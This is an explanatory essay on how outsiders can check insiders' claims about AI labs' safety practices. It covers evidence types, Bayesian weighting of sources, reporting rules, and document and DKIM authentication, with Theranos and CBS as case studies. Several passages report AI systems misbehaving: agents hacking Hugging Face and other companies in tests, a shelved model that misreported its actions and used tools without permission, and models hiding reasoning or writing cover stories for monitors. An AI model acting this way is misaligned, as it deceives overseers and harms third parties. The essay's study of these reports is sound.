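# How outsiders can verify an insider's claims about an AI lab's safety practices

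## What an insider's claim asserts and what would confirm it

Employees of AI companies sometimes say in public that their employer skipped a safety test, secured its systems poorly or broke a promise. Verifying such a claim means corroborating it with evidence that does not depend on the person who made it. This is hard because insiders often cannot show their evidence and outsiders cannot look for it themselves. An insider here is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who learned something through work for the company. An outsider is anyone without normal access to the company's systems, such as a reporter, a regulator, a court, an investor or an independent researcher.

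A lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models; OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the best known. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. Labs run many evaluations before releasing a model and keep the detailed logs private. Outsiders get the system card, a report on tests and safeguards that the lab publishes with the model. Labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards that apply at each level of capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI introduced it as a description of its "processes to track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic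 risks".

So outsiders can read the rules and the summary of results, but they cannot see the work in between. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, lists safety and security practices and pre-release testing among the areas where the public lacks information. It recommends a "trust but verify" policy that includes protection for whistleblowers.

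An insider who takes evidence outside the company risks losing their job. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who had broken its rules on confidential material, according to a spokesperson cited in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the material had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July as its chief futurist, thought the company had disclosed too little. He did not want safety researchers to have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), but he thought the case depended on what kind of information the three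 had handled. Outsiders cannot tell what kind it was. Like many whistleblowers' accusations, OpenAI's is hard for them to check because the evidence is on OpenAI's own systems.

### Five types of claim

The evidence needed to confirm an insider's claim depends on what the claim asserts. The simplest kind of claim is that an event happened, such as someone cutting a test short. One good piece of evidence can be enough to confirm it, such as a log of when the test started and ended, a message telling staff to stop, or the account of a colleague who was in the room. A log showing that the test ran to its planned end would refute it. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of an essay by the former OpenAI employee David Robinson, contains a claim of this type, that a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut the model down, and that someone stopped the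 run by hand two and a half hours later. The timestamps of the alarm and the manual stop would confirm or refute this claim.

An omission is much harder to confirm. If an insider says that a required review did not happen, no single trace can confirm it, because a review that never happened and one that nobody recorded both leave nothing behind. To confirm the omission, someone has to show that the rules called for a review, that reviews at this lab normally produce a record, and that no record turned up in a search of every place it could be. Only someone with full access can do that search. The insider also usually knows less than the claim asserts; "there was no review" often means "I never saw one". The lab can refute the claim much more easily, by producing the review with a date that can be verified.

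Other claims describe a state of affairs, for example that too many people can access the model weights. An access list would confirm or refute this if "too many" were defined as a number. The list must be dated, since a lab can change its permissions in an afternoon. Sometimes the lab itself confirms a claim. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that labs had been running models internally without safeguards. Chan was speaking as an outsider, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted this about particular tests. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked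 three companies. An admission against a company's own interest is about the strongest evidence an outsider can get, but these admissions cover only those tests and don't show how common the practice is.

An insider who says a lab broke a promise is making a claim about what the lab promised and what it did, and outsiders can usually check only the first. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to its Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling future AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". His statement doesn't establish a breach, because OpenAI's July 2023 announcement had worded the pledge as 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years. The team could have been short of computing power in its first year without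 OpenAI having broken that promise yet. Confirming a breach would require the usage records and agreement on what "secured to date" meant and how the share was to be spread over the four years. Vague terms protect the company that made the promise, because records can't show a breach until the terms have a settled meaning.

The last type of claim is a judgment, such as that the company is reckless. Robinson's resignation illustrates how far an outsider can get in verifying one. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay that The Atlantic published on October 3, 2026, he wrote that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". His standard was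 that of nuclear plants and airports, where layers of backup stop one human mistake from turning into a disaster. He also blamed culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so outsiders can't use the easiest test, which is to check the company's conduct against a specific rule.

Outsiders can check some of the facts behind the judgment, such as the run that continued for two and a half hours after an alarm. Robinson also wrote, in 新智元's rendering, that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. Staff biographies would show whether OpenAI employed such people. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Reuters it pauses training or holds back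 models when it needs to slow down, and that a spokesperson told Bloomberg it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. Robinson and OpenAI could agree on all these facts and still disagree, because they differ on how much care is enough. Facts can support or undermine a judgment but cannot verify it, since it rests partly on a standard the speaker has chosen.

Predictions are even harder to confirm. Geoffrey Irving, another former OpenAI employee, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, and The News International observed that nobody can test such a figure. An outsider can ask what Irving saw that led him to that estimate, and check those observations.

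### Four questions about one piece of evidence

Suppose an engineer gives a reporter an evaluation log in which a test planned for ten days stops after three, and says the lab cut it short to make a launch date. This raises four questions: whether the engineer is an insider, whether the log is genuine, whether the test stopped after three days, and whether the launch date was the reason. People often treat an answer to one of these as an answer to all of them.

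Payroll records or former colleagues can establish that the engineer worked at the lab, but the engineer may not have been on the team that ran the test. Authentication can establish that the log came from the lab's systems and that nobody has altered it. But a genuine log can be incomplete, and the team may have recorded the rest of the test under another file name. Even if the test did end on day three, the reason could be innocent. The software may have crashed and the team may have run everything again the following week, or the model may have already shown the dangerous ability that the test was meant to detect, so that seven more days would have added nothing.

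A "no" to one question does not imply a "no" to the others either. A forged memo can describe something that really happened, and a person who lied about their job title may still have seen the log.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what they mean. OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face test establishes that the safeguards were off, but testers can have a legitimate reason to turn them off, which is to measure a model's full capabilities. The admission is therefore consistent with a lab that did not care or one that used a normal method and contained it badly. To tell which, an outsider would need the test plan and whatever staff wrote about containment before the test began.

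### How much one more source adds

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about how far a piece of evidence should move an outsider. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Say an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that a lab cut a required test short. A source then describes it happening, and the outsider thinks this account is five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 5 to 4, or about 56%. A second, independent source of equal strength multiplies the odds by five again, to 25 to 4, or about 86%.

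If the second source only repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 56%, because that person would pass the story on whether or not it was true, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Two sources are independent if, given whether the claim is true, hearing the story from one doesn't change how likely the other is to tell it. Two engineers who each watched the test are close to independent, while two who read the same message about it are not. Many real pairs lie in between, and a second source with a likelihood ratio of 2 would bring the odds in the example to 10 to 4, or 71%.

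For example, several outlets reported Robinson's essay within two days, but all of them relied on his account. They even differed on his role. Reuters said he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, while The News International said he wrote them.

Claims backed by many sources need the same care. More than two dozen people told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, about internal debates in which many employees no longer believed that the labs could safely release their strongest models. If 24 such accounts were independent, and each was only twice as likely to be given if the models were too dangerous than if they were not, they would turn odds of 1 to 4 that the models are too dangerous into roughly four million to one. Nobody should be that sure, because colleagues sit in the same meetings and read the same test results. Mills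 also did not name the sources, so a reader cannot tell how many of them had run a test themselves. The accounts do support well the narrower claim that the worry is widespread among the people Mills reached, but whether the models are too dangerous is partly a judgment.

The factor of five in the example is a guess, and the result depends on it. A single source moves the outsider from 20% to only 33% with a factor of two, but to 71% with a factor of ten. Most of the useful argument about a source is about the bottom of the fraction, which is how likely this person would be to say this if it were false. That likelihood depends partly on motive. 爱范儿 reported that after Robinson's essay, some commenters wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. The disclosure would help, and it may make the source more credible, because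 a person who still holds shares loses money if the public believes the accusation and is therefore less likely to make a false one.

A lab's flat denial is very weak evidence that a damaging claim is false, because most companies would deny such a claim whether or not it was true. A partial concession is more informative. Replying to Mills, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

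The same arithmetic applies to a missing record. If 19 out of 20 reviews at a lab leave a signed form, a complete search is 20 times as likely to find no form if the review never happened as if it did. If the odds that the lab skipped the review were 1 to 4 before the search, finding no form raises them to 20 to 4, a probability of 83%. If only half of reviews leave a form, the same result raises the probability to only 33%. It is therefore harder to show that a lab skipped a review when its records are sloppy.

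### How much proof is enough

No single probability makes a claim "verified". It depends on what the outsider means to do with it.

| Outsider | What the proof has to justify | How much it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Publishing the claim | Enough to satisfy the newsroom's rules on sources; less if the story presents the claim as an allegation |
| Regulator opening an inquiry | Asking the lab for records | A reason to suspect a breach |
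| Civil court | Making the lab pay or change its conduct | Usually more likely than not, on evidence that the lab has had a chance to challenge |
| Researcher | Treating the claim as a finding that others can build on | No fixed level; data and methods that others can check, with the uncertainty stated |

A regulator needs the least evidence to open an inquiry, because an inquiry is a way of getting evidence. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency with investigative powers may use them on mere suspicion that someone is breaking the law, or just to assure itself that nobody is.

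A regulator could act on the claim that stood at 56% after one source, and might have done so at 20%. A cautious reporter would look for a second person who saw the test. A researcher could enter the case in a dataset as an allegation but should not count it as a skipped test. The outsider's 56% would not necessarily meet a civil court's more-likely-than-not standard, because the judge or jury would not start from the outsider's odds. They would hear only the evidence that the rules admit, after the lab's lawyers had cross-examined the source. In some kinds of case, the plaintiff must also plead specific facts before gaining any right to the lab's files. The regulator needs the least proof and has the power to demand the rest, and whistleblower laws generally protect an insider who goes to an authority better than one who goes to the press.

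## How reporters check a source's testimony

Reporters cannot compel a lab to hand over its records, so they mostly check a source's claims by talking to the source, other people who were there, and the company. Many newsrooms publish rules for this. The Associated Press lets a reporter rely on an unnamed source only if the material is information rather than opinion or speculation, nobody will provide it on the record, and the source is reliable and in a position to know it directly. An editor must know who the source is. The agency also normally looks for a second source, and its reporters must give anyone portrayed negatively in a story reasonable time to respond.

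### The steps

Suppose an engineer says a ten-day test stopped after three days but has no log to show it. The reporter first confirms that the engineer worked at the lab, on which team and when. A payslip or confirmation from two former colleagues is usually enough. The dates can matter more than the job title, because someone who left in March would not have seen a test in May.

Next the reporter asks how the engineer knows each part of the story. The engineer may have seen the test stop, read in a chat channel that the launch date was the reason, and heard over lunch that a manager had overruled the safety team. Only the first is eyewitness testimony, and accounts usually include claims the source didn't witness.

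The reporter then asks for particulars, such as the model's internal name, the day the test stopped, who gave the instruction and who else was on the call. These details are useful because any of them could turn out to be false. They also make a second source much more useful. Say the engineer says the test stopped on the 12th, and a colleague, asked only when it stopped, gives the same date. If the two had invented their dates separately, in a month with 20 working days, they would agree about one time in 20. If the engineer is right and the colleague would remember the date four times out of five, a match is 16 times as likely (0.8 ÷ 0.05). A reporter who asks "Did it stop on the 12th?" gets much weaker evidence, because a colleague who wants to help may just say yes.

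The calculation fails if the two sources have discussed their accounts, so the reporter asks each whom they have talked to and what they have read. If both make the same mistake, such as naming a manager who was on leave that week, they probably got the story from the same place.

A source's motive is a reason to check their testimony more carefully, but seldom a reason to stop checking it. Roose (2024) reported in The New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Kokotajlo also put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. His refusal makes it unlikely that he was lying for money, but his estimate suggests that he might read an ambiguous event as a dangerous one. Neither fact can settle whether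 a particular event took place, so reporters still have to check his account.

Last, the reporter puts the claims to the company, one by one and in enough detail for someone there to look them up, and records which ones it confirms, denies or leaves unanswered. This is fair to the company and also checks the story, because the company may know something the source did not, such as a later rerun of the test. But the company also learns what the reporter has and can start looking for whoever supplied it.

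### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that investors had valued at $9 billion, claimed to run the full range of blood tests on a few drops of blood. John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal spent ten months checking it and faced much the same obstacle as a reporter investigating an AI lab. He told MPR News in *On the 'Bad Blood' of Theranos* (2018) that the company invoked trade secrets with everyone, so outsiders could not see the machine or verify the claims.

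John Carreyrou's investigation of Theranos began with a tip from Adam Clapper, a pathologist who blogged about the industry, and a handful of second-hand sources, according to Business Insider's *The reporter who broke the Theranos saga wide open pinpoints the moment*. After several weeks, he reached a former employee who agreed to talk in confidence. He then took several more months to corroborate this person's account with other former employees, some of whom let him review documents, as the Journal explained in Bosse's *How they did it* (2016). Carreyrou later revealed that this "first and most important source" was Adam Rosendorff, the former director of the Theranos laboratory, according to Dark Daily's *Former Wall Street Journal Reporter John Carreyrou Reveals Ex-Theranos CLIA Laboratory Director*.

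Two junior employees had seen the problem more closely. Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the Theranos board, had compared the company's reports on its tests with the experiments behind them. In one report, the company said that a test for a sexually transmitted infection caught 95 percent of cases, but the two sets of experiments gave 65 and 80 percent. Erika Cheung ran quality-control checks in the laboratory, testing samples whose correct result was already known. She saw the machines fail these checks and colleagues discard results that did not fit. Shultz and Cheung were friends and had discussed their worries, so their accounts were not fully independent, but each had looked at data rather than repeating a rumour. Both left in the spring of 2014, so they could not know how the machines performed after that.

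Carreyrou also looked for evidence outside the company. He visited doctors' offices around Phoenix, where Theranos was selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies, and found one doctor through a bad review on Yelp. After an abnormal Theranos result, one of this doctor's patients spent four hours in an emergency department and had two MRI scans, then went home when new blood tests came back normal, Vesely wrote in *‘Don’t believe the hype’*. The patient had no connection with the former employees and no grudge against Theranos. But every laboratory makes mistakes, and Fortune (2015) fairly called the examples in the Journal's first article anecdotal. A few bad results show that errors happened, but someone had to see the quality-control records to learn how often.

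Theranos used its right of reply mostly to attack the sources. Its president flew to Arizona, where some doctors said he pressed them to recant, and its lawyer David Boies went to the Journal's newsroom twice. Carreyrou told Chief Executive that people had followed and threatened his sources (*Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes And Cult Of Personality CEOs*). After publication on October 15, 2015, the company dismissed them as "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees and industry incumbents" who "were never in a position to understand Theranos' technology". This claim about their basis of knowledge was badly wrong about the former director of the laboratory.

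The records came out through the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories, which inspected Theranos that autumn. CMS first withheld the detailed findings, and KQED could only relay unnamed people's claim to the Journal that the laboratory had run a blood-clotting test on 81 patients over six months despite erratic quality checks. The Journal later obtained the full report. It showed that 29 percent of the quality checks on the company's own devices in October 2014 fell outside the range Theranos considered acceptable, and that one hormone test failed 87 percent of its checks in February 2015, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. If the acceptable range was two standard deviations either side of the average, a common choice, a machine working properly would fail about 5 percent of its checks. Results on a vitamin B12 test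 varied by 34 to 48 percent of their average, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Federal inspection finds Theranos devices often failed its own quality tests*. Theranos kept using the machines, Fortune (2016) noted.

These figures corroborate Shultz and Cheung unusually well, because they come from the company's own files and cover months after both had left. CMS (2016), in a letter of March 18, 2016, also faulted Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for its Edison device before May 15, 2014. Theranos answered that it had run checks before that date. CMS accepted this but found no evidence of what rule had determined how many checks to run or which results to accept. Everything Shultz and Cheung saw happened before May 15, 2014, and a laboratory without a rule for bad results has little to stop its staff from discarding them.

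Lawyers for Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, later objected that Carreyrou had prodded his sources to contact regulators and had "possibly biased the agencies' findings", Dark Daily reported. The inspection was not fully independent of those sources. CMS called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey", and Cheung had sent it a complaint. But a complaint can only influence where inspectors look, and it could not change the results that Theranos had recorded a year earlier. Theranos eventually voided two years of results from its own machine.

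### The India test

Kokotajlo claimed that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of the Bing search engine in India without approval from the deployment safety board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review new models for major risks before release. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Kokotajlo told Roose that he "was told" the approval was missing. He added that after the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing acting strangely, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. His testimony was very hard to check because it was second-hand and concerned an omission.

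Microsoft did have a review rule. In a policy document, it dated the board's processes to 2021 and described thresholds that trigger a review "in advance of their first release". The public evidence included a complaint that a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. She wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those that Roose and others received from the new Bing in February 2023. Gupta could hardly have copied them, since she posted three months earlier. Semafor reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, had claimed "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

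The forum posts show that a chatbot was misbehaving in India. They don't identify the underlying model, and Microsoft described Sydney in 2023 as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had been testing there since late 2020. A reporter with only these posts could not have shown that GPT-4 was involved.

Before Roose's article appeared on June 4, 2024, Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied the claim, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The first version of the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, includes only this denial from Microsoft. While the denial stood, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the India test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and noted that Microsoft denied it. Within weeks of publication, Microsoft reversed itself, and the Times added a second statement from Shaw. He said that "after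 more research" the company had found a small "flight" (a trial on some of a product's users) in Bing that drew partly on an early form of GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and had approved them later.

Microsoft thus confirmed the test, the model and the missing review. Shaw's statement did not address whether the board then stood by during the wider rollout, so that claim still rested on Kokotajlo's account. In 2026 a named witness came forward, Jacob Hilton, who was an OpenAI researcher when the review was missed. In a New Yorker article quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Hilton recalled that the review "just was kind of completely ignored". The same article described an employee asking an OpenAI board member whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Hilton and Kokotajlo had signed the same open letter in 2024, so a sceptic could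 count them, though not Microsoft, as one camp.

### One week for GPT-4o, and a shelved model

The 2024 reports on GPT-4o concern a test that took place but may have been too short. In a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date. The testers completed the evaluations in a single week. The Post reported that the sources were anonymous because they feared retaliation. One of them said that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Reporters could check that claim against the date on an invitation.

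The paper then found a representative of the team that ran the tests, also unnamed, who agreed that they had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. The representative volunteered details that an outsider with access to the company could check: the team had rehearsed the tests before the model was ready, it had warned OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have little time to analyse the results, and executives had agreed in April to launch an earlier version if anything alarming turned up. These details make OpenAI look better than the three critics did, and they came from a person whose job was to defend the process. Both sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough. A record of which tests the team had planned and which it completed would have helped answer that question, whereas more witnesses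 would not have helped much.

OpenAI conceded more over GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Journal on September 28, 2026, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release because of concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff on the record that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She also said it was worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times reaching for outside tools even if that might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed the cancellation the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

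Jain was in a position to know, and cancelling a launch costs a company money, so there is little reason to doubt that the tests went badly. Her account is weaker evidence of how the company reached its decision. Researchers may have had to fight for it, or executives may have agreed at once, and a company that wants a reputation for caution would describe both the same way. An outsider would also need the model's scores, its predecessor's scores, and the standard it failed to meet to judge how far it fell short.

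### What a company's answer is worth

A flat denial is only weak evidence that an accusation is false. If a company denies 95 percent of false accusations and 80 percent of true ones, an outsider who thought an accusation 50 percent likely to be true should lower that to about 46 percent after a denial. Microsoft's first answer looked like stronger evidence because it was specific. Shaw ruled out every OpenAI model, so the company could not argue later that an early version of GPT-4 was not really GPT-4. A company that knows the facts will seldom risk a false statement that specific. But the words "after more research" suggest that whoever supplied the first answer did not know the facts. A spokesperson is usually a second-hand source, so the reporter should ask how the company checked its denial and whether it spoke to the engineers who ran the test.

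Whether a "no comment" is evidence for an accusation depends on how the company usually responds. Google declined to comment to Roose on the 2024 open letter, and Microsoft pointed to a blog post when Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange with Sydney. If a company leaves 40 percent of true accusations unanswered and 20 percent of false ones, silence doubles the odds that the accusation is true. Silence is not evidence either way from a company that never discusses internal matters. Few reporters have a good enough record of a company's past responses to know which kind it is.

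Narrow denials are useful because the reporter can compare them with the claim and see what they leave out. One claim about GPT-4o was that OpenAI's testing took one week, under pressure to meet a launch date. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and conceded only that the launch had put staff under stress. That reply doesn't dispute the week or the pressure. This doesn't amount to an admission, since companies often answer a general charge in general terms, but the reporter now knows to ask how long the tests took.

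CMS was stricter with Theranos than a reporter can be. Theranos replied to one finding after another that "no patient impact is expected", and CMS rejected these replies because the company had not shown how it reached that conclusion. CMS also found a form recording that the laboratory had finished checking a material on January 14, 2016, four days before the material arrived. Someone had reviewed the form without noting the problem. A reporter can also ask an AI lab for the documents behind its denial, but the lab is free to refuse.

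### Many voices, few particulars

The Axios report of November 2026 has far more sources than any of these cases but is harder to check. More than two dozen people told Mills that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The report gives no model, test or date for these central claims, so nobody can look for the test logs and neither company can refute the claims.

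Mills described the sources only as "familiar with the internal debates", and some were outside the two companies. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The Associated Press's rule would bar reporters from quoting an unnamed source for that, because it is a forecast. The fear that executives will choose profit over safety is also a forecast, though an employee could support it by citing a time they did.

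The companies' replies do not contradict the account. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow more security work, which is the easiest statement in the exchange to check. Staff at both companies had also voiced related worries under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September that there was a real chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). These statements make it easier to believe that the worry exists inside both labs, but they can't confirm what happened in the tests, and some of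 Mills's sources may have formed their views by reading them.

A follow-up could start with a single incident. If three of the two dozen sources independently reported watching a model write a false account of its reasoning, and named the same model and week, their reports would be stronger evidence than the other twenty-one opinions. An incident is much easier to check when it has a date and involved another company, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows.

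### The case against unnamed sources

Critics of anonymous sourcing point out that readers cannot weigh a source's motives, or tell whether five sources each witnessed an event or four of them heard about it from the fifth. The Post's readers, for example, could not know whether its three anonymous critics of OpenAI had lost an argument inside the company, or whether all three had sat in the same meeting. An editor who knows the names can check, but readers then have to trust the editor.

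A specific claim can be checked without knowing who made it. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team. In the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quoted, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put the actual share at between 1 and 2 percent, and a researcher on the team added that most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputed. Usage records would establish the share and the cluster, whatever the sources' motives. Those motives matter only while OpenAI keeps the records private, as is usual.

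The reply is also weaker when sources share an origin. Four people can repeat the same wrong figure from the same slide, and a reporter will find out only by asking each of them where the number came from. Specific details can also expose a source, because the fewer people who know a detail, the more easily the company can work out who disclosed it. Reporters therefore often know more than they print, and Mills may have withheld model names and test dates that would have exposed someone. A newsroom can still tell readers how its sources know. "Three people who ran the test" identifies hardly anyone at a large lab, and it is much more informative than "people familiar with the matter".

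## How leaked documents are authenticated

A document can confirm an insider's account without anyone relying on the insider's memory, if it is what the source says it is and nobody has altered it.

Length and technical detail used to be good evidence that a document was real, because few hoaxers would spend weeks on a fake. AI has made that evidence much weaker. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how, in January 2026, someone posing as a software engineer sent the reporter Casey Newton a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page "confidential" paper full of charts and formulas. The paper fooled Newton at first, but it was nonsense, and Google's Gemini had generated the badge. He estimated that a hoaxer could now generate such a paper in minutes.

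### Six checks

The first check is provenance, the record of where a document came from and who has handled it. A reporter asks whether the source downloaded the file, photographed it or got it from someone else, and whether the source's job gave them access to it. When Newton asked his source for a colleague who could explain the paper, the source answered "Not really". When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted the account. Genuine sources also refuse to give their names, so this didn't prove the paper was a hoax, but it left Newton with no record of where the paper came from.

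The second test is internal consistency. A genuine lab memo dated March cannot use a code name that the lab chose in June, or address someone by a title they got in the autumn. The hoaxer's badge had "Uber Eats" on it where a real one would have "Uber", according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026). A subtler fault was that the hoaxer's paper supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including ones unrelated to its subject, so a paper on software architecture contained a long section on evading regulators. People at work write documents for their own purposes, so a real one would be unlikely to confirm a whistleblower's entire list of accusations.

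Reporters next compare the leaked document with documents known to be genuine, ideally from the same team and the same months. Newton showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who said that such companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents. The engineer was relying on memory. Having genuine documents is better, because a reporter can then compare templates, numbering and confidentiality labels line by line.

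The fourth check is metadata, the information that software stores with a file, such as the author's username and the times it was created and last changed. If a memo is dated March but its file dates from June, the source should explain why. There may be an innocent reason, since copying or exporting a file often resets its dates. Matching dates are weak evidence, because anyone can fake them by setting a computer's clock back before saving the file or by editing the metadata with free software.

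Someone who received the document can often help authenticate it. The reporter asks this person what it said before showing them the leaked copy, so that the copy doesn't influence their account. Last, the reporter asks the company, which in fairness must have a chance to respond anyway. Companies confirm damaging documents more often than one might expect. If 400 employees received a memo, any of them could expose a false denial.

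### The memos that CBS broadcast

On September 8, 2004, CBS broadcast memos with dates from the early 1970s which suggested that President George W. Bush had disobeyed an order while serving in the Texas Air National Guard and that a senior officer wanted Bush's record improved. Their supposed author, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, had died in 1984. CBS had only photocopies, from a retired Guard officer named Bill Burkett, so experts had no ink or paper to test. Bloggers soon noticed that the letter spacing looked like a modern word processor's. One retyped a memo in Microsoft Word with its default settings and got an almost exact match.

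CBS (2005) later acknowledged that none of the experts it consulted would authenticate the memos, and that it had defended them for 12 days. The independent panel found that CBS had made almost no attempt to learn whether the critics were right, according to PBS (2005).

Comparing the memos with genuine ones from Killian's office would have caught the problem, because it would have shown how that office typed its memos. Some typewriters of the period could space letters proportionally, so arguing over what was technically possible in 1972 could not settle the matter. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, said after the broadcast that she had not typed the memos. One of them, dated August 1973, also described pressure from Colonel Walter Staudt, who had retired about a year and a half earlier.

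CBS tried to confirm the memos with Killian's former superior, Bobby Hodges, but read them to him over the phone instead of showing them to him. When he saw them, he said he thought they were fakes. Checking where the memos came from would have stopped the story earliest. CBS never traced them past Burkett, who later admitted lying to the network about who had given them to him.

The panel did not conclude with certainty that the memos were forgeries, and the media lawyer James Goodale criticized its work in *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather* (2005). Knox thought the memos reflected how Killian felt about Bush. These points do little to defend CBS, because it had presented the memos as authentic without establishing that they were.

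### What a signed email proves

Emails often come with a much stronger check, a signature that the mail server adds called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Engineers designed it so that a receiving server could tell whether a message bearing a bank's domain really came from the bank.

1. The sending server computes a hash of the message body, which is a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes.
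2. It computes a second hash from some of the headers, usually including the sender, subject and date, together with the first hash. As Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, explained, the second hash therefore depends on the body as well.
3. It signs the second hash with a private key and puts the signature in a header, along with the name of the domain and a label for the key.
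4. Anyone who wants to check the email uses that name and label to look up the matching public key in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domains.
5. The checker recomputes both hashes from the email and tests whether the signature fits them.

In the common RSA method, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is a pair of numbers, *e* and *n*. Leaving out some standard padding, if the second hash is *h*, the server computes a signature *s* and the checker tests it like this:

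s = h^d mod n  (server)

s^e mod n = h  (checker)

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The second operation undoes the first, and working out *d* from the public numbers is impractical if *n* is large enough. In 2012 Google was using a 512-bit key, which was small enough for a mathematician to crack.

Suppose an engineer leaks an email in which a manager tells staff to end a test early. A valid DKIM signature from the lab's domain proves that a server holding the lab's key signed exactly this text, so the engineer cannot have changed it. It doesn't prove that the test ended early, or that the manager wrote the message, since somebody else could have used the account. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* adds that the sender's server may have been hacked. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion, one of DKIM's designers warned that a hacker who steals a server's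 mail probably has its signing key too, and could then create and backdate messages. Few lab employees could get that key, but a mail administrator might, which is a reason to ask where even a signed email came from.

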